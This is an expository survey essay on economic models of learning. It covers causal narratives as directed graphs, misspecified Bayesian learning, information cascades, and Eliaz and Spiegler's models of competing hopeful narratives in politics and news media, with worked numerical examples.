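# Competing causal narratives and learning from wrong models in economic theory

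## Learning from data, from choices and from stories

In economic theory, learning means revising a belief in response to evidence. The evidence may be raw data, other people's choices, or the reasons people give for those choices. For a long time, economists mostly assumed that learners know how their evidence is generated and only have to weigh it correctly. Two newer bodies of work drop that assumption. Research on causal narratives treats people as interpreting data through a story about what causes what, and examines which stories win adherents and spread. Research on misspecified learning examines what people come to believe in the long run when their model of the world, or of one another, excludes the truth. In both, people can become sure of something false even when they have plenty of good data.

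In an invented dataset covering 100 quarters, a country's interest rates and inflation are both high in 40 quarters and both low in 40. In ten of the rest only interest rates are high, and in the other ten only inflation is. One story is that high rates cause inflation because firms pass their borrowing costs on to customers. Another is that the central bank raises rates because prices are already climbing. Under the borrowing-cost story, the chance that both are high is the 50% chance of high rates times the 80% chance of inflation when rates are high. Under the central-bank story, it is the 50% chance of inflation times the 80% chance of high rates when inflation is high. Both products are 40%, and the two stories fit the other 60 quarters equally well, so more data of the same kind will never show which is true. Yet anyone who wants lower prices should cut rates if the borrowing-cost story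 is true and raise them if the central-bank story is. In *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, a survey of this research, Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026) mention the voter who gets the causation backwards and blames the central bank for the inflation it is fighting.

Suppose the voter has a neighbour with no view of her own. She can either see how he votes or ask him for the story behind his vote. When would she learn less from the story than from the vote?

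Someone who hears the reason for a choice usually sees the choice too, so she has more information than someone who only sees the choice. If the reason truthfully reports evidence and she knows how to weigh it, she is never worse off for hearing it. This is much less clear if the reason offers a way of interpreting the evidence, since a bad interpretation can make her misread data she already had. Whether hearing reasons helps is also a question for users of AI systems, which often print a rationale, the written reasons for an answer. A rationale can be unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect what actually produced the answer.

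### Bayes' rule, and models that leave out the truth

A learner who is unsure which of two states of the world is true, A or B, starts with a *prior*, the probability she gives each state before she sees any data. Her *model* of the data is a rule saying how probable each observation would be if A were true and how probable if B were. The probability that the model gives, under a particular state, to what she in fact observed is the *likelihood* of that state. Bayes' rule puts these together:

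P(A | data) = P(data | A) · P(A) / [P(data | A) · P(A) + P(data | B) · P(B)]

Odds are often easier to work with. The odds on A after seeing the data equal the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of the two likelihoods.

Suppose restaurants A and B are equally likely to be the better one, and a guidebook picks the better one 70% of the time. If the guidebook recommends A, the odds that A is better go from 1:1 to 7:3, a probability of 70%. If a second guidebook, equally accurate and written independently, also recommends A, the odds rise to 49:9, a probability of about 84.5%. If the second guidebook recommends B instead, the two recommendations cancel out and the odds return to 1:1.

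All of this depends on the model being *correctly specified*, which means that some state or parameter the learner considers reproduces the process that generates the data. She need not know which one. A *misspecified* model has no such candidate. Suppose nine more guidebooks come out, each copying the original, and the learner takes all ten for independent work. Her model implies about a 97% chance that the ten will not all agree, whichever restaurant is better, but in reality they always do. If all ten recommend A, she correctly calculates from her model that the odds in favor of A are nearly 4,800 to 1. She is then 99.98% sure that A is better, although the recommendation is wrong three times in ten.

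The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how badly one probability distribution, q, predicts data drawn from another, p:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · ln[p(x)/q(x)]

The sum runs over the possible observations x. The result is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if some x has positive probability under p but zero probability under q. Swapping p and q can change the result.

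Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and a learner considers only two possibilities, 50% and 80%. The divergence of the truth from the 80% hypothesis is 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.8) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.2), or about 0.028. For the 50% hypothesis it is about 0.082. Each toss therefore moves her log odds towards 80% by an average of 0.054, the difference between the two. After 100 tosses with 70 heads she favours 80% by about 224 to 1, and after a thousand she is almost certain of it, although both hypotheses are wrong and 80% is only the closer one.

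### Causal stories as graphs

Economists usually write down a causal story as a *directed acyclic graph* (DAG), a tool borrowed from computer science. A DAG joins variables with one-way causal arrows that never form a loop. Each arrow runs from a cause (the "parent") to an effect. Under the graph, the joint probability of all the variables is the product of each variable's probability given its parents. For a chain X → Y → Z, this is P(X) · P(Y | X) · P(Z | Y). For the graph X → Y ← Z, in which X and Z both cause Y and neither affects the other, it is P(X) · P(Z) · P(Y | X, Z). A person with a graph in mind estimates these probabilities from observed frequencies.

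Ambuehl and colleagues do this for a hypothetical dataset with sixteen observations of three yes-or-no variables. The dataset is easier to follow if the variables have names, which can be drawn from another example in their survey, taken from the economist Ran Spiegler. In that example, a person takes a dietary supplement that hides the symptom of a disease but does not treat the disease. X stands for taking the supplement, Y for a normal blood reading and Z for being healthy.

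| Takes supplement | Healthy | People | With a normal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 4 | 1 |
| No | Yes | 4 | 3 |
| Yes | No | 4 | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | 4 | 3 |

The true graph is supplement → reading ← health, but suppose someone fits the chain supplement → reading → health to the same sixteen people. Six of the eight people who take the supplement have a normal reading, compared with four of the eight who do not. Six of the ten people with a normal reading are healthy, compared with two of the other six. These figures are accurate, but combining them along the chain implies that a person who takes the supplement has a 53.3% chance of being healthy and a person who does not has a 46.7% chance. In fact, half of the people who take the supplement are healthy, as are half of those who do not, and the supplement has no effect on health.

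Anyone who used the table to compare supplement-takers directly with the rest would see this. But the chain has no arrow from supplement to health, so a person who trusts it has no reason to make the comparison. The chain is also the more hopeful of the two stories, which may be part of its appeal.

The sixteen cases are only weak evidence against the false graph, as measured by the KL divergence. The true graph, once fitted, reproduces the table exactly, so its divergence is zero. The false graph, a chain, has a divergence of about 0.032 per person once fitted, so the whole table is only about 1.7 times as probable under the true graph as under the false one. With 1,600 people in the same proportions, the evidence would be overwhelming for a reader who considered both graphs possible.

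Interest rates and inflation are a harder case. Two graphs are *Markov equivalent* if they allow exactly the same patterns of association in observed data, and rates → inflation and inflation → rates are such a pair. What separates them is intervention. To work out what happens if somebody sets a variable by hand, one deletes the arrows that lead into it and leaves the rest of the graph alone. If inflation drives rates, setting the rate by hand cuts the only link between the two variables, and in this two-variable graph inflation does not respond at all. If rates drive inflation, the link survives. (Advice to raise rates therefore needs one more arrow, from today's rates to later prices.)

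A false causal chain can mislead by much more than seven percentage points. Ambuehl and colleagues report a result by Eliaz and co-authors about two uncorrelated quantities, such as salt consumption and longevity. If an analyst links them through one intermediate variable, such as blood pressure, the chain can imply a correlation as high as 0.5. With enough well-chosen intermediate variables, the implied correlation can come arbitrarily close to 1.

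### Watching what other people choose

Choices come without a story. The benchmark for what people can learn from them dates from two papers of 1992.

In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) describes a hundred people choosing in turn between neighbouring restaurants, A and B. The prior probability that A is better is 51%. Each person also has a private signal, a piece of evidence that only they can see, and all the signals are equally good. Ninety-nine signals favour B, but the person whose signal favours A arrives first and chooses A. The second person infers the first person's signal from that choice. It cancels her own signal, which leaves only the prior, so she chooses A too. She would also have chosen A if her signal had favoured it, so the people behind her learn nothing from her choice. The third person is therefore in the same position as the second, and so is everyone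 after. All hundred choose A, although their combined evidence makes it practically certain that B is better. Each follower harms those behind her by disregarding her own evidence, an effect Banerjee calls the herd externality.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, gave the phenomenon its usual name, *information cascade*. In a cascade, each person rationally copies earlier choices regardless of their own evidence. They list communication among the possible causes of conformity, but argue that credible and costless communication would lead everyone to the correct answer, and so cannot explain why crowds go wrong. They concentrate on observed choices because these carry the least information, but add that, since "actions speak louder than words", the information actions do convey may be the most credible.

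In a numerical example, A and B are equally likely, and each person's private signal is right with probability 0.7, independently of the others. People choose in turn and see every earlier choice but no earlier signal. Anyone who finds the two options equally good follows their own signal. Banerjee makes the same assumption about ties, one of several that keep herding to a minimum.

Ann chooses first and follows her signal, so Bob can infer it from her choice. If his own signal agrees with hers, he chooses as she did. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out, he is indifferent, and he follows his own. Either way, his choice reveals his signal. Suppose both chose A. Carol then starts from odds of 49:9 in favour of A. A signal for B multiplies those odds by 3/7, which leaves 7:3, so she still thinks A is 70% likely. She therefore chooses A whatever her signal. Dan understands this and learns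 nothing from her choice, so he is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him. If Ann and Bob had chosen differently, Carol would have started from even odds, as Ann did, and Dan would have been in Bob's position. A cascade therefore starts as soon as one option leads by two choices.

The chance that the cascade is right follows from taking people in pairs. Both members of a pair have correct signals with probability 0.7² = 0.49 and both have wrong ones with probability 0.3² = 0.09. These are also the starting probabilities in *Detection of phase transition in generalized Pólya urn in information cascade experiment* (2015), which uses the same rule for ties. With the remaining probability, 0.42, the pair splits and the process begins again. So the probability of a correct cascade is

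0.49 · (1 + 0.42 + 0.42² + …) = 0.49/0.58 ≈ 84.5%

*Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) gives the expected number of people before a cascade begins as 2/(1 − 2p + 2p²), where p is the accuracy of the signals. At p = 0.7, that is about 3.4 people.

The chance of a correct cascade depends on the rule for ties. In the original model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, an indifferent person tosses a coin. Bob's agreement with Ann is then weaker evidence, because he may have had a contrary signal and copied her only after the toss. With this rule, the chance of a correct cascade falls to about 75%.

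An 84.5% success rate is better than the 70% that each person would manage alone, but much worse than the group could achieve by pooling its signals. If a hundred people could see one another's signals and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than once in ten thousand times. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the three decades of work that followed, centres on this comparison. When people can see one another's signals, the shared evidence keeps growing and beliefs approach the truth, whereas if they see only choices, it stops growing after the first few people.

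Although a herd can be wrong, its members are not overconfident. Once a cascade on A has begun, an onlooker who sees all the choices but has no signal of her own gives A odds of 49:9, which is again 84.5%, and her estimate stays there however many more people join. Economists call this estimate the public belief. It equals the frequency with which such herds are right, as Bikhchandani and colleagues point out for cascades in general in their survey. People inside the herd also have their own signals, so they are about 93% confident in A if their signal agrees with the crowd and 70% if it does not.

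A cascade is easy to break because the public odds behind it stay modest. Suppose a long cascade on A is under way and somebody publishes one new signal in favour of B, as accurate as a private one. The public odds on A drop from 49:9 to 7:3. The next person whose private signal favours B is then indifferent between A and B and follows that signal, so the copying stops.

Extra information can also make a group worse off by starting the copying too soon. If Ann's signal is right 71% of the time instead of 70%, and everybody knows it, Bob defers to her even when his own signal disagrees, and so does everyone else. The whole queue then relies on Ann's signal alone and is right 71% of the time, when it would otherwise have been right 84.5% of the time. The survey mentions an old remedy from the Talmud, which says that judges on the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority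 so that junior judges spoke before they could defer to senior ones.

### What correct learners cannot get wrong

A group of rational people with a correct model cannot become certain of something false. Suppose A is true and a learner starts with odds of 1 on B, the false state. A single signal multiplies these odds by 3/7 with probability 0.7 and by 7/3 with probability 0.3, so the average multiplier is 0.3 + 0.7 = 1. The odds on B rise and fall but stay the same on average. This also holds for any other kind of evidence, including other people's choices, as long as the learner's model of it is right. A quantity that is never negative and always averages 1 has zero probability of growing to infinity. The probability that the odds ever reach 99, which means 99% confidence in B, is at most 1/99.

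The same is true of the cascade. It leaves the odds on the false option at 9/49 with probability 0.845 and at 49/9 with probability 0.155, so the average is exactly 1.

Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, built their analysis on this property, known as the martingale property, and found that whether the group also reaches the truth depends on how strong the strongest private signals can be. Signals are *bounded* if there is a limit to how much any one of them can change a belief. For example, a signal that is right 70% of the time never changes the odds by more than a factor of 7/3, so once the public odds pass 7/3, no one's private signal can change their choice. Signals are *unbounded* if arbitrarily strong ones can occur, however rarely. In that case, if everyone has the same preferences, the public belief converges to the truth, and from some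 point on everyone chooses correctly.

The reason is that, however long a herd has run, someone may still arrive with a signal strong enough to make them break from it, and everyone who comes later can infer how strong that signal must have been. If the public belief settled permanently at some uncertain level, each further choice would still be a small piece of evidence, because the person making it could have dissented. Enough of this evidence would eventually move the belief, so it can only settle at the truth.

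How reassuring this result should be is debatable. No dataset could distinguish extremely rare, extremely strong signals from signals that never occur, and Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude in their survey that the choice between the two assumptions is largely a matter of convenience. Convergence can also be so slow that the expected number of people who choose wrongly along the way is infinite. Strong signals alone also don't guarantee correct learning. Smith and Sørensen show that if people have different preferences, beliefs can settle at a point where past choices no longer offer anyone a decisive lesson. In *Learning About Informativeness*, Huang (2026) lets people be unsure whether their signals carry any information. If the signals are informative, everyone still ends up choosing correctly, but in some cases they never become sure that they have.

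None of these failures makes anyone certain of a falsehood, because in all of them people have a correct model of the signals and of one another. Without such a model, even unbounded signals do not guarantee that people learn the truth. *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2024) shows that people who overrate the quality of others' evidence can herd on the wrong choice permanently.

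## Hopeful stories: how competing causal narratives share public opinion

Spiegler (2016), in *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations*, gave economists their standard account of how people draw false conclusions from complete and accurate records. His decision maker has access to the true long-run distribution p of several variables, including the choices that other people made before him. He also has a causal graph R in mind, which may be wrong. If R(i) stands for the supposed direct causes of variable i, he believes

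p_R(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁ | x_R(1)) · p(x₂ | x_R(2)) · … · p(xₙ | x_R(n))

This is the *Bayesian-network factorization formula*, the general version of the products in the inflation and supplement examples. Every factor on the right is a true frequency, taken from a record long enough to rule out sampling error, so any error comes from his choice of factors. Any distribution of three variables equals p(x) · p(y | x) · p(z | x, y). Someone who believes the chain x → y → z replaces the last factor with p(z | y), which leaves the distribution unchanged only if x does not help predict z among cases with the same y.

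In the supplement example it does. Under the chain, everyone with a normal blood reading has the same 60% chance of being healthy. But among people with a normal reading, three of the four who didn't take the supplement were healthy, compared with three of the six who did. Spiegler (2017) calls this the dieter's dilemma in the lecture *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution* and uses it as a parable about people who value a worthless action because they misread its causal role.

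Since the records include other people's choices, behaviour affects belief. Suppose the supplement keeps masking the disease at the same rate, but the share of people who take it changes. When hardly anyone takes it, the chain implies that it raises the chance of being healthy by 12.5 percentage points. When half of people take it, the implied gain is 6.7 points. As the share approaches 100%, the gain falls to zero, because a normal reading is then no sign of health. If people think the supplement is worth its price only when the implied gain is at least 6.7 points, its use settles at one half. Since the belief depends on behaviour as well as on the wrong graph, one has to find a belief and a pattern of behaviour that sustain each other.

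Governments can make the same kind of mistake. In the 2014 version of *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations*, Spiegler shows how misreading the cause of the correlation between public debt and output can lead to poor fiscal policy. He also shows how a central banker with a misspecified Phillips curve (the relation between inflation and unemployment) can choose too much inflation.

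### A story for every policy

Spiegler's decision maker has a single causal graph. In *A Model of Competing Narratives*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2020) model a public that chooses among competing graphs and prefers the more hopeful ones. They define a narrative as a causal graph of a few selected variables that connects a policy with an outcome everyone cares about.

In the working paper of the same title, Eliaz and Spiegler (2018) give the example of a story about US trade policy, in which the policy affects imports from China, which in turn affect manufacturing jobs. Protection is correlated with fewer imports, and fewer imports with more jobs, so the story makes protection look good for employment. This is misleading if technological change is what actually makes imports and jobs move in opposite directions. Such a story is a *lever* narrative, because policy supposedly affects the middle variable.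 In an *opportunity* narrative, the extra variable is an outside condition that affects the outcome alongside the policy, as in policy → outcome ← condition.

Everyone in the model wants the same things, so all disagreement comes from beliefs. A policy d is the share of the time in which the government takes one of two actions, a = 1 rather than a = 0. The outcome y is either good (1) or bad (0). People also have an ideal policy d\*, the one they would choose if policy had no effect on the outcome, which in this model is the truth. For someone who believes the story R, the policy d is worth

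U = d · p_R(y = 1 | a = 1) + (1 − d) · p_R(y = 1 | a = 0) − C(d − d\*)

The first two terms are the chance of a good outcome according to the story. They measure *anticipatory utility*, the satisfaction a person gets from expecting a good outcome. The last term is the loss in utility from departing from the ideal policy. This loss is zero at the ideal and rises so slowly at first that a very small departure barely reduces utility.

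In equilibrium, every story-policy pair with a following must give the highest U of any available pair, and the historical frequency of the action a = 1, written α, must equal the average of the prevailing policies, weighted by how often each prevails. The frequency α matters because the public fits its stories to the historical record, which depends on what past governments did. The weights could be shares of the population at one moment, but Eliaz and Spiegler prefer to read them as shares of time, with different stories dominating public opinion in turn.

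### Hawks, doves and a hostile regime

Their main example concerns policy towards a rival country with a hostile regime. The action is hawkish (a = 1) or dovish (a = 0), and the good outcome is the fall of the regime. Policy makes no difference to this: the chance of regime change is 50% either way. The third variable is nationalism in the rival country, which is strong if policy is hawkish and the regime survives, and weak otherwise. In equilibrium, policy turns out to be hawkish in 2 − √2 of all periods, or about 58.6%. A thousand periods then look like this:

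| Policy | Regime | Nationalism | Periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkish | Falls | Weak | 293 |
| Hawkish | Survives | Strong | 293 |
| Dovish | Falls | Weak | 207 |
| Dovish | Survives | Weak | 207 |

The lever story is policy → nationalism → regime. Nationalism is weak in half of the hawkish periods and in all of the dovish ones. The regime falls in 500 of the 707 periods with weak nationalism, or 70.7%, and never falls when nationalism is strong. Multiplying along the chain gives a 70.7% chance that the regime falls under a dovish policy and half of that, 35.4%, under a hawkish one, so anyone who believes this story will want a more dovish policy.

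The opportunity story is policy → regime ← nationalism. In this story, policy does not influence nationalism, so the overall frequency of weak nationalism, 70.7%, applies under either policy. The regime fell in every period that combined a hawkish policy with weak nationalism, so the story gives a hawkish policy a 70.7% chance of success. Under a dovish policy, the regime fell in half of the periods with weak nationalism, so the story gives it a 35.4% chance. The hawkish estimate is too high because weak nationalism is much rarer in hawkish periods than in the record as a whole.

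That last figure also depends on the chance of regime change in dovish periods with strong nationalism, but the record has no such periods. Eliaz and Spiegler fill the gap by allowing a vanishingly small number of them, and in their derivation they set the chance of regime change in these periods to zero. If it were 50% instead, the chance of regime change under a dovish policy would also be 50% in the opportunity story, and the equilibrium would be different.

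How far each story moves policy from the ideal, which is 50% hawkish, depends on the cost C. If C is k times the squared distance from the ideal, believers in the opportunity story want a policy of 1/2 + √2/(8k) and believers in the lever story want 1/2 − √2/(8k). With k = 1, these are 67.7% and 32.3% hawkish. Each pair of story and policy gives U = 0.562, compared with 0.5 for someone who knows the truth and stays at the ideal. People actually get 0.469 from either pair, since they bear the cost of leaving the ideal and gain nothing by it. The average policy is 58.6% hawkish if the opportunity story prevails about 74% of the time.

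The two stories share public opinion because each becomes less attractive as the policy it supports becomes more common:

| Share of periods with hawkish policy | Chance of regime change if dovish, under the lever story | Chance of regime change if hawkish, under the opportunity story |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 90% |
| 58.6% | 71% | 71% |
| 90% | 91% | 55% |

After a long run of hawkish governments, weak nationalism has occurred mostly where the regime fell, so it looks like the key to success and the lever story gains support. After a long run of dovish governments, nationalism has been weak almost all the time, so the opportunity story implies that a hawkish government would nearly always find the conditions it needs.

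The working paper states this result for every k above about 0.354, but the formulas are consistent only up to a k of about 2.06. If the cost is steeper than that, even believers in the opportunity story want a policy less than 58.6% hawkish, so no mixture of the two policies can average 58.6%, and the opportunity story prevails alone.

The data behind each story refute the other story. In the lever story, policy affects the regime only through nationalism, so policy should make no difference when nationalism is weak. But in the periods of weak nationalism, which are the ones the opportunity story is based on, the regime fell every time under a hawkish policy and half the time under a dovish one. In the opportunity story, policy does not affect nationalism, yet in the data behind the lever story, nationalism was weak in half of the hawkish periods and all of the dovish ones.

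A listener who noticed this might give up on stories and look at the record directly. She would correctly find that the regime fell in half of the hawkish periods (293 of 586) and half of the dovish ones (207 of 414). Eliaz and Spiegler consider it just as natural for her to decide that all narratives are wrong and keep the one that feels best. They also point out that the two stories would no longer clash if they used different variables that happened to follow the same pattern, since neither would then draw attention to data that count against the other.

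### Why one policy cannot win for good

At the equilibrium frequencies, the opportunity story implies that the regime falls in 56% of periods overall, but it actually falls in 50%. The public could detect this error without thinking about causes. The lever story implies exactly 50%, because its errors about the effects of hawkish and dovish policies cancel out at the current mix of policies.

The difference comes from the shape of the graphs. A graph is *perfect* if any two direct causes of the same variable have an arrow between them. A simple chain is perfect because no variable in it has two causes. The opportunity graph is imperfect because policy and nationalism both point to the regime, with no arrow between them. Whatever the data, a perfect graph reproduces the frequency of each individual variable correctly, so it can mislead people only about departures from present policy, not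 about how things are going under it. A related result in *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions be Systematically Fooled?* (Spiegler, 2016) is that a person's forecasts are free of systematic bias if and only if the graph behind them is perfect.

It seems reasonable to assume that people will stop believing a story that is wrong about the present. If that rules out the opportunity story in the foreign-policy example, the bias changes direction. With k = 1, the public believes the lever story half the time, with a policy that is 34.2% hawkish, and holds correct beliefs the other half, with the ideal policy. Overall, policy is then hawkish 42.1% of the time, down from 58.6%.

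Eliaz and Spiegler prove a general result about polarization for perfect graphs. If the available stories are varied enough to make either action look better than it is, exactly two policies prevail in any equilibrium, one on each side of the ideal.

The proof starts from the assumption that a single policy prevails for good. The historical frequency of the action would then equal that policy, and no perfect graph could exaggerate how well it was working. If the policy differed from the ideal, people would be giving up their ideal for no extra hope, and they would do better to return to it. If the policy was the ideal, some story would make a small move in one direction look beneficial. Because a small move away from the ideal involves almost no loss, that story and the slightly different policy would together be more attractive than the ideal. Either way, the single policy could not last.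 Once there are two policies, the historical average lies between them, and each side can credit its own departure from the average with benefits that nobody has observed.

This conclusion holds even though everyone in the model has the same ideal and access to the same records, and a public that knew the truth would choose the ideal policy every time. Eliaz and Spiegler note that any kind of false belief, not only one based on a causal graph, would produce the same result as long as it left the present undistorted and could favour either action.

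### How far a chain can stretch the truth

Eliaz and Spiegler show that any story with a perfect graph, however complicated, can be replaced by a simple chain in which each variable leads to the next. The chain produces the same beliefs about what the policy does and uses no more variables, though they may be different ones. A storyteller with enough variables to choose from therefore loses nothing by using only chains.

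Eliaz, Spiegler and Weiss (2019), in *Cheating with (Recursive) Models*, worked out how much a chain of variables can exaggerate a correlation. They imagine an analyst who wants to show that two quantities are strongly related and can pick the variables in between, but cannot tamper with the data. A drug company, for instance, may not yet have ten-year survival rates for a new drug. It can instead choose a biological marker, measure how the dose affects it, look up how the marker relates to survival, and multiply the two correlations.

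Suppose the dose and survival are unrelated. A marker that follows the dose very closely cannot also follow survival closely. The squares of its correlations with the two cannot add up to more than 1, so the product of those correlations cannot exceed 0.5, the limit for one intermediate variable.

The general formula has a neat geometric reading. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, and two unrelated variables are at 90 degrees to each other. An intermediate variable halfway between them is at 45 degrees to each, and cos 45° · cos 45° = 0.5. Two intermediate variables divide the right angle into three steps of 30 degrees, which gives (cos 30°)³, or about 0.65. If the true correlation is r and the chain has n variables in all, the largest correlation it can imply is

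[cos(arccos(r)/(n − 1))]ⁿ⁻¹

Two unrelated quantities can appear to have a correlation as high as 0.88 when a model places nine variables between them. This limit applies to linear models that get the mean and variance of every variable right, so a sceptic who checked the variables one at a time would find nothing wrong.

A dishonest analyst would still have to find a suitable variable, but large datasets make that easy. Eliaz and colleagues tried this with World Health Organization data, in which urban population and liver cancer deaths among men have a correlation of 0.05. Treating coal consumption as the causal link between them raises the implied correlation to 0.43 and gives a plausible story in which cities burn coal and coal causes cancer. The false correlations they could produce were modest with ten candidate variables but came close to the limit of 0.5 with several hundred.

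### Coalitions and scapegoats

Political groups differ in their tastes as well as their beliefs. *False Narratives and Political Mobilization* (Eliaz, Galperti and Spiegler, 2025) studies platforms that combine a policy, a coalition of groups and a story about what causes good outcomes. Only the policy actually affects the outcome. One policy produces the good outcome with probability q, and the other never does. A *tribal* narrative credits the outcome to which groups were in or out of power, and a *denial* narrative credits it to outside forces. A platform's support is the chance of a good outcome according to its story, multiplied by how much its members like its policy for other reasons. Only the platforms with the most support prevail.

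In a two-party version, public services succeed only if taxes are high. Both parties' supporters would rather have low taxes, those of party 2 especially. To put numbers on it, let services always succeed under high taxes (q = 1), and let low taxes have an appeal of 5 to party 2's supporters and 4 to party 1's, while high taxes have an appeal of 3 to party 1's supporters and less to party 2's. The equilibrium is then:

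| Party in power | Taxes | What its story credits for good services | Share of time | Implied chance of good services | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | High taxes | 60% | 100% | 3 |
| 2 | Low | Outside forces | 20% | 60% | 3 |
| 1 | Low | Party 1 being in power | 20% | 75% | 3 |

If the true story were the only one, nobody would support low taxes, because everyone would know that services would fail. Because some people believe the false stories, low-tax platforms can win, and services fail 40% of the time. Both low-tax platforms depend on the past good services that high taxes produced. Party 1 governed in 80% of periods and services were good in three quarters of those, so its supporters can believe that having their party in office keeps services good, even when it cuts taxes.

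Eliaz and colleagues describe how such a society would cycle. After a long period of high taxes, services have almost always been good, so people easily believe that services are good regardless, and party 2 wins with low taxes and the denial story. Services then get worse, which makes that story less convincing. But party 1 still has an excellent record, so it returns to power, this time with low taxes. Once its record has worsened too, the true story is again the most attractive and high taxes come back. The swings get smaller as the history gets longer, until each platform's share of the time settles at its equilibrium value.

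With more than two groups, tribal stories are ones in which the governing groups blame those left out of government. In another of the paper's examples, national security requires a hawkish policy, which two left-wing factions reject. The Right rejects a dovish policy, and the Centre accepts either but prefers the dovish one. Suppose the hawkish policy has an appeal of 1 to both the Right and the Centre, and the dovish policy has an appeal of 4 to the Centre and 1 to each left-wing faction. The Right and the Centre then govern together a third of the time, with a hawkish policy and the true story. For another third, the Centre governs alone with a dovish policy and attributes security to keeping both left-wing factions out. In the remaining third, the Centre governs with one of the left-wing factions and blames the other.

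The Centre turns away a faction that likes its policy because the record looks better for governments without the Left. Past hawkish governments, the only ones that achieved security, never included it. Hawkish periods make up 40% of the periods without the scapegoat when the Centre governs with one faction and blames the other, and 50% when it blames both. The gain in credibility exactly offsets the loss of supporters. The two factions never govern together, although one of the prevailing stories is about the Left as a whole.

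### News with a story attached

Eliaz and Spiegler (2026), in *News Media as Suppliers of Narratives (and Information)*, apply the same idea to news outlets. They assume an outlet keeps its audience by making people hopeful. In their model, the outlet chooses both how accurately to report current conditions and which story to tell about what determines success. If the outlet had to tell the true story, it would have no reason to slant the news, because people with correct beliefs get, on average, what they expect, and full information allows them to get more.

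The outlet can do better when a false story is available. In the example called the American dream, the audience is aspiring entrepreneurs deciding whether to develop a product. Being first to succeed pays off only if there is demand, but demand attracts competitors, which makes it harder to be first. Suppose there is demand half the time, and an entrepreneur's chance of being first is 40% with demand and 85% without it. The prize is worth 1 and trying costs 0.2. A fully informed entrepreneur tries only when there is demand, for an average payoff of 0.5 · (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.1.

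The best strategy for the outlet is to tell an *empowering* narrative, in which success depends only on one's own effort, and to slant its reports. With these numbers, it always reports demand when there is demand, and reports it half the time when there is none. Entrepreneurs try whenever they read good news, and two thirds of the good news is true. They are first in 55% of these attempts. Because their narrative leaves out market conditions, they multiply 55% by two thirds and expect to win the prize in 37% of attempts. The true figure is 27%, because they are less likely to be first when there is demand, which is the only time being first is worth anything. Averaged over good and bad news, they expect a payoff of 0.125 and get 0.05.

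The effect here requires both the false story and the slanted news. With full information, entrepreneurs would try only when there was demand, the record would contain no misleading successes, and the empowering story would do no harm. The effect also depends on demand and success moving in opposite directions. If everyone in the audience has the same tastes and good conditions make success more likely, the outlet can do no better than to report the truth.

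Audiences with different tastes are easier to mislead. Suppose the cost of trying is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the chance of being first is 50% with demand and 100% without. Then a single platform that controls which outlets people can read does best by giving them no information. People with costs below 3/11 adopt the empowering story and always try. Everyone else adopts a denial story, in which neither effort nor market conditions matter, and never tries. The second group can be hopeful because the records include the first group's successes, and under the denial story anyone could succeed.

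In this example, competition between outlets restores accurate reporting but does not get rid of false stories. People with costs below 1/3 learn the truth and try when there is demand. Those with costs above 1/3 prefer a *fatalistic* story, in which success depends only on conditions, and never try. Those with costs between 1/3 and 1/2 would gain from trying when there is demand. Eliaz and Spiegler show that with other numbers, competition leaves some people worse off than the single platform would.

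The presence of people who know the truth does not necessarily eliminate the false story. Eliaz and Spiegler (2024), in an earlier version of *News Media as Suppliers of Narratives (and Information)*, add such people to an audience whose members otherwise have the same tastes. If only a few know the truth, the outlet keeps the empowering story and slants its reports less. If nearly everyone does, it reports accurately but adds the fatalistic story for the rest.

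### Do people choose stories by hope?

All of these models assume that people prefer the story that makes them most hopeful. The main defence of this assumption, which Eliaz and Spiegler make, is that a single voter has almost no influence over policy. A comforting belief therefore does her almost no harm, even if the whole public is badly harmed when everyone reasons the same way.

This is a fair defence for voters but a weak one for entrepreneurs, who lose their own money by believing the wrong story. For news audiences, Eliaz and Spiegler rely on a different account, in which people try various outlets and drift towards the one that makes them feel best, without weighing the stories against each other. That is a plausible account of how people pick a news channel. It is less clear that they would keep betting their savings on what they heard there, and the model includes no way for them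 to learn from their losses.

Another objection is that bad news sells. Eliaz and Spiegler reply that audiences often want drama, that bad things happening to other people may not count as bad news, and that a report full of negative words can still be hopeful if it blames bad outcomes on bad decisions. They add that an outlet may exaggerate a danger to make its favoured solution look better. These replies are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to test, because both cheerful and alarming coverage fit it. A useful test would have to measure whether the audience believes that something can be done.

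Evidence from the Covid-19 pandemic gives the theory some support. *Competing Narratives and Belief Cycles* (2023) documents people switching back and forth between the correct belief that preventive behaviour curbs infection and the incorrect belief that it does not. Ordinary learning does not easily explain this, since evidence should accumulate in one direction. The switches followed exposure to conflicting information and changes in how much risk people perceived. Both this paper and *Competing Narratives in Action* (2024) explain the switching with a version of Eliaz and Spiegler's model. The 2024 paper attributes it to motivated beliefs and finds that wrong narratives raise infection rates. Neither paper separates the effect of hope from other causes, since a person who hears conflicting claims may change her mind because she finds the latest one convincing.

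The part of the theory about causal graphs is easier to test than the part about hope. *Subjective Causality in Choice* (2021) proves that a person who fits a wrong graph to true data must choose in certain consistent ways, so choices that break these patterns would be enough to show that she is not doing this. Without a restriction of this kind on how beliefs can go wrong, any choice would be compatible with some false belief.

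Much also depends on how passive the audience is. In the foreign-policy example, a public that checked stories against the full table, or picked the one that best explained it, would reject both the lever and the opportunity story. The graph that matches the table is policy → nationalism ← regime, in which policy has no effect on the regime. Burkovskaya and Starkov (2026), in *Causal Persuasion*, study more demanding listeners, who see the true distribution of every variable they have heard of and accept a causal claim only when the data rule out all the alternatives. Nobody can persuade them that causation runs opposite to its true direction.

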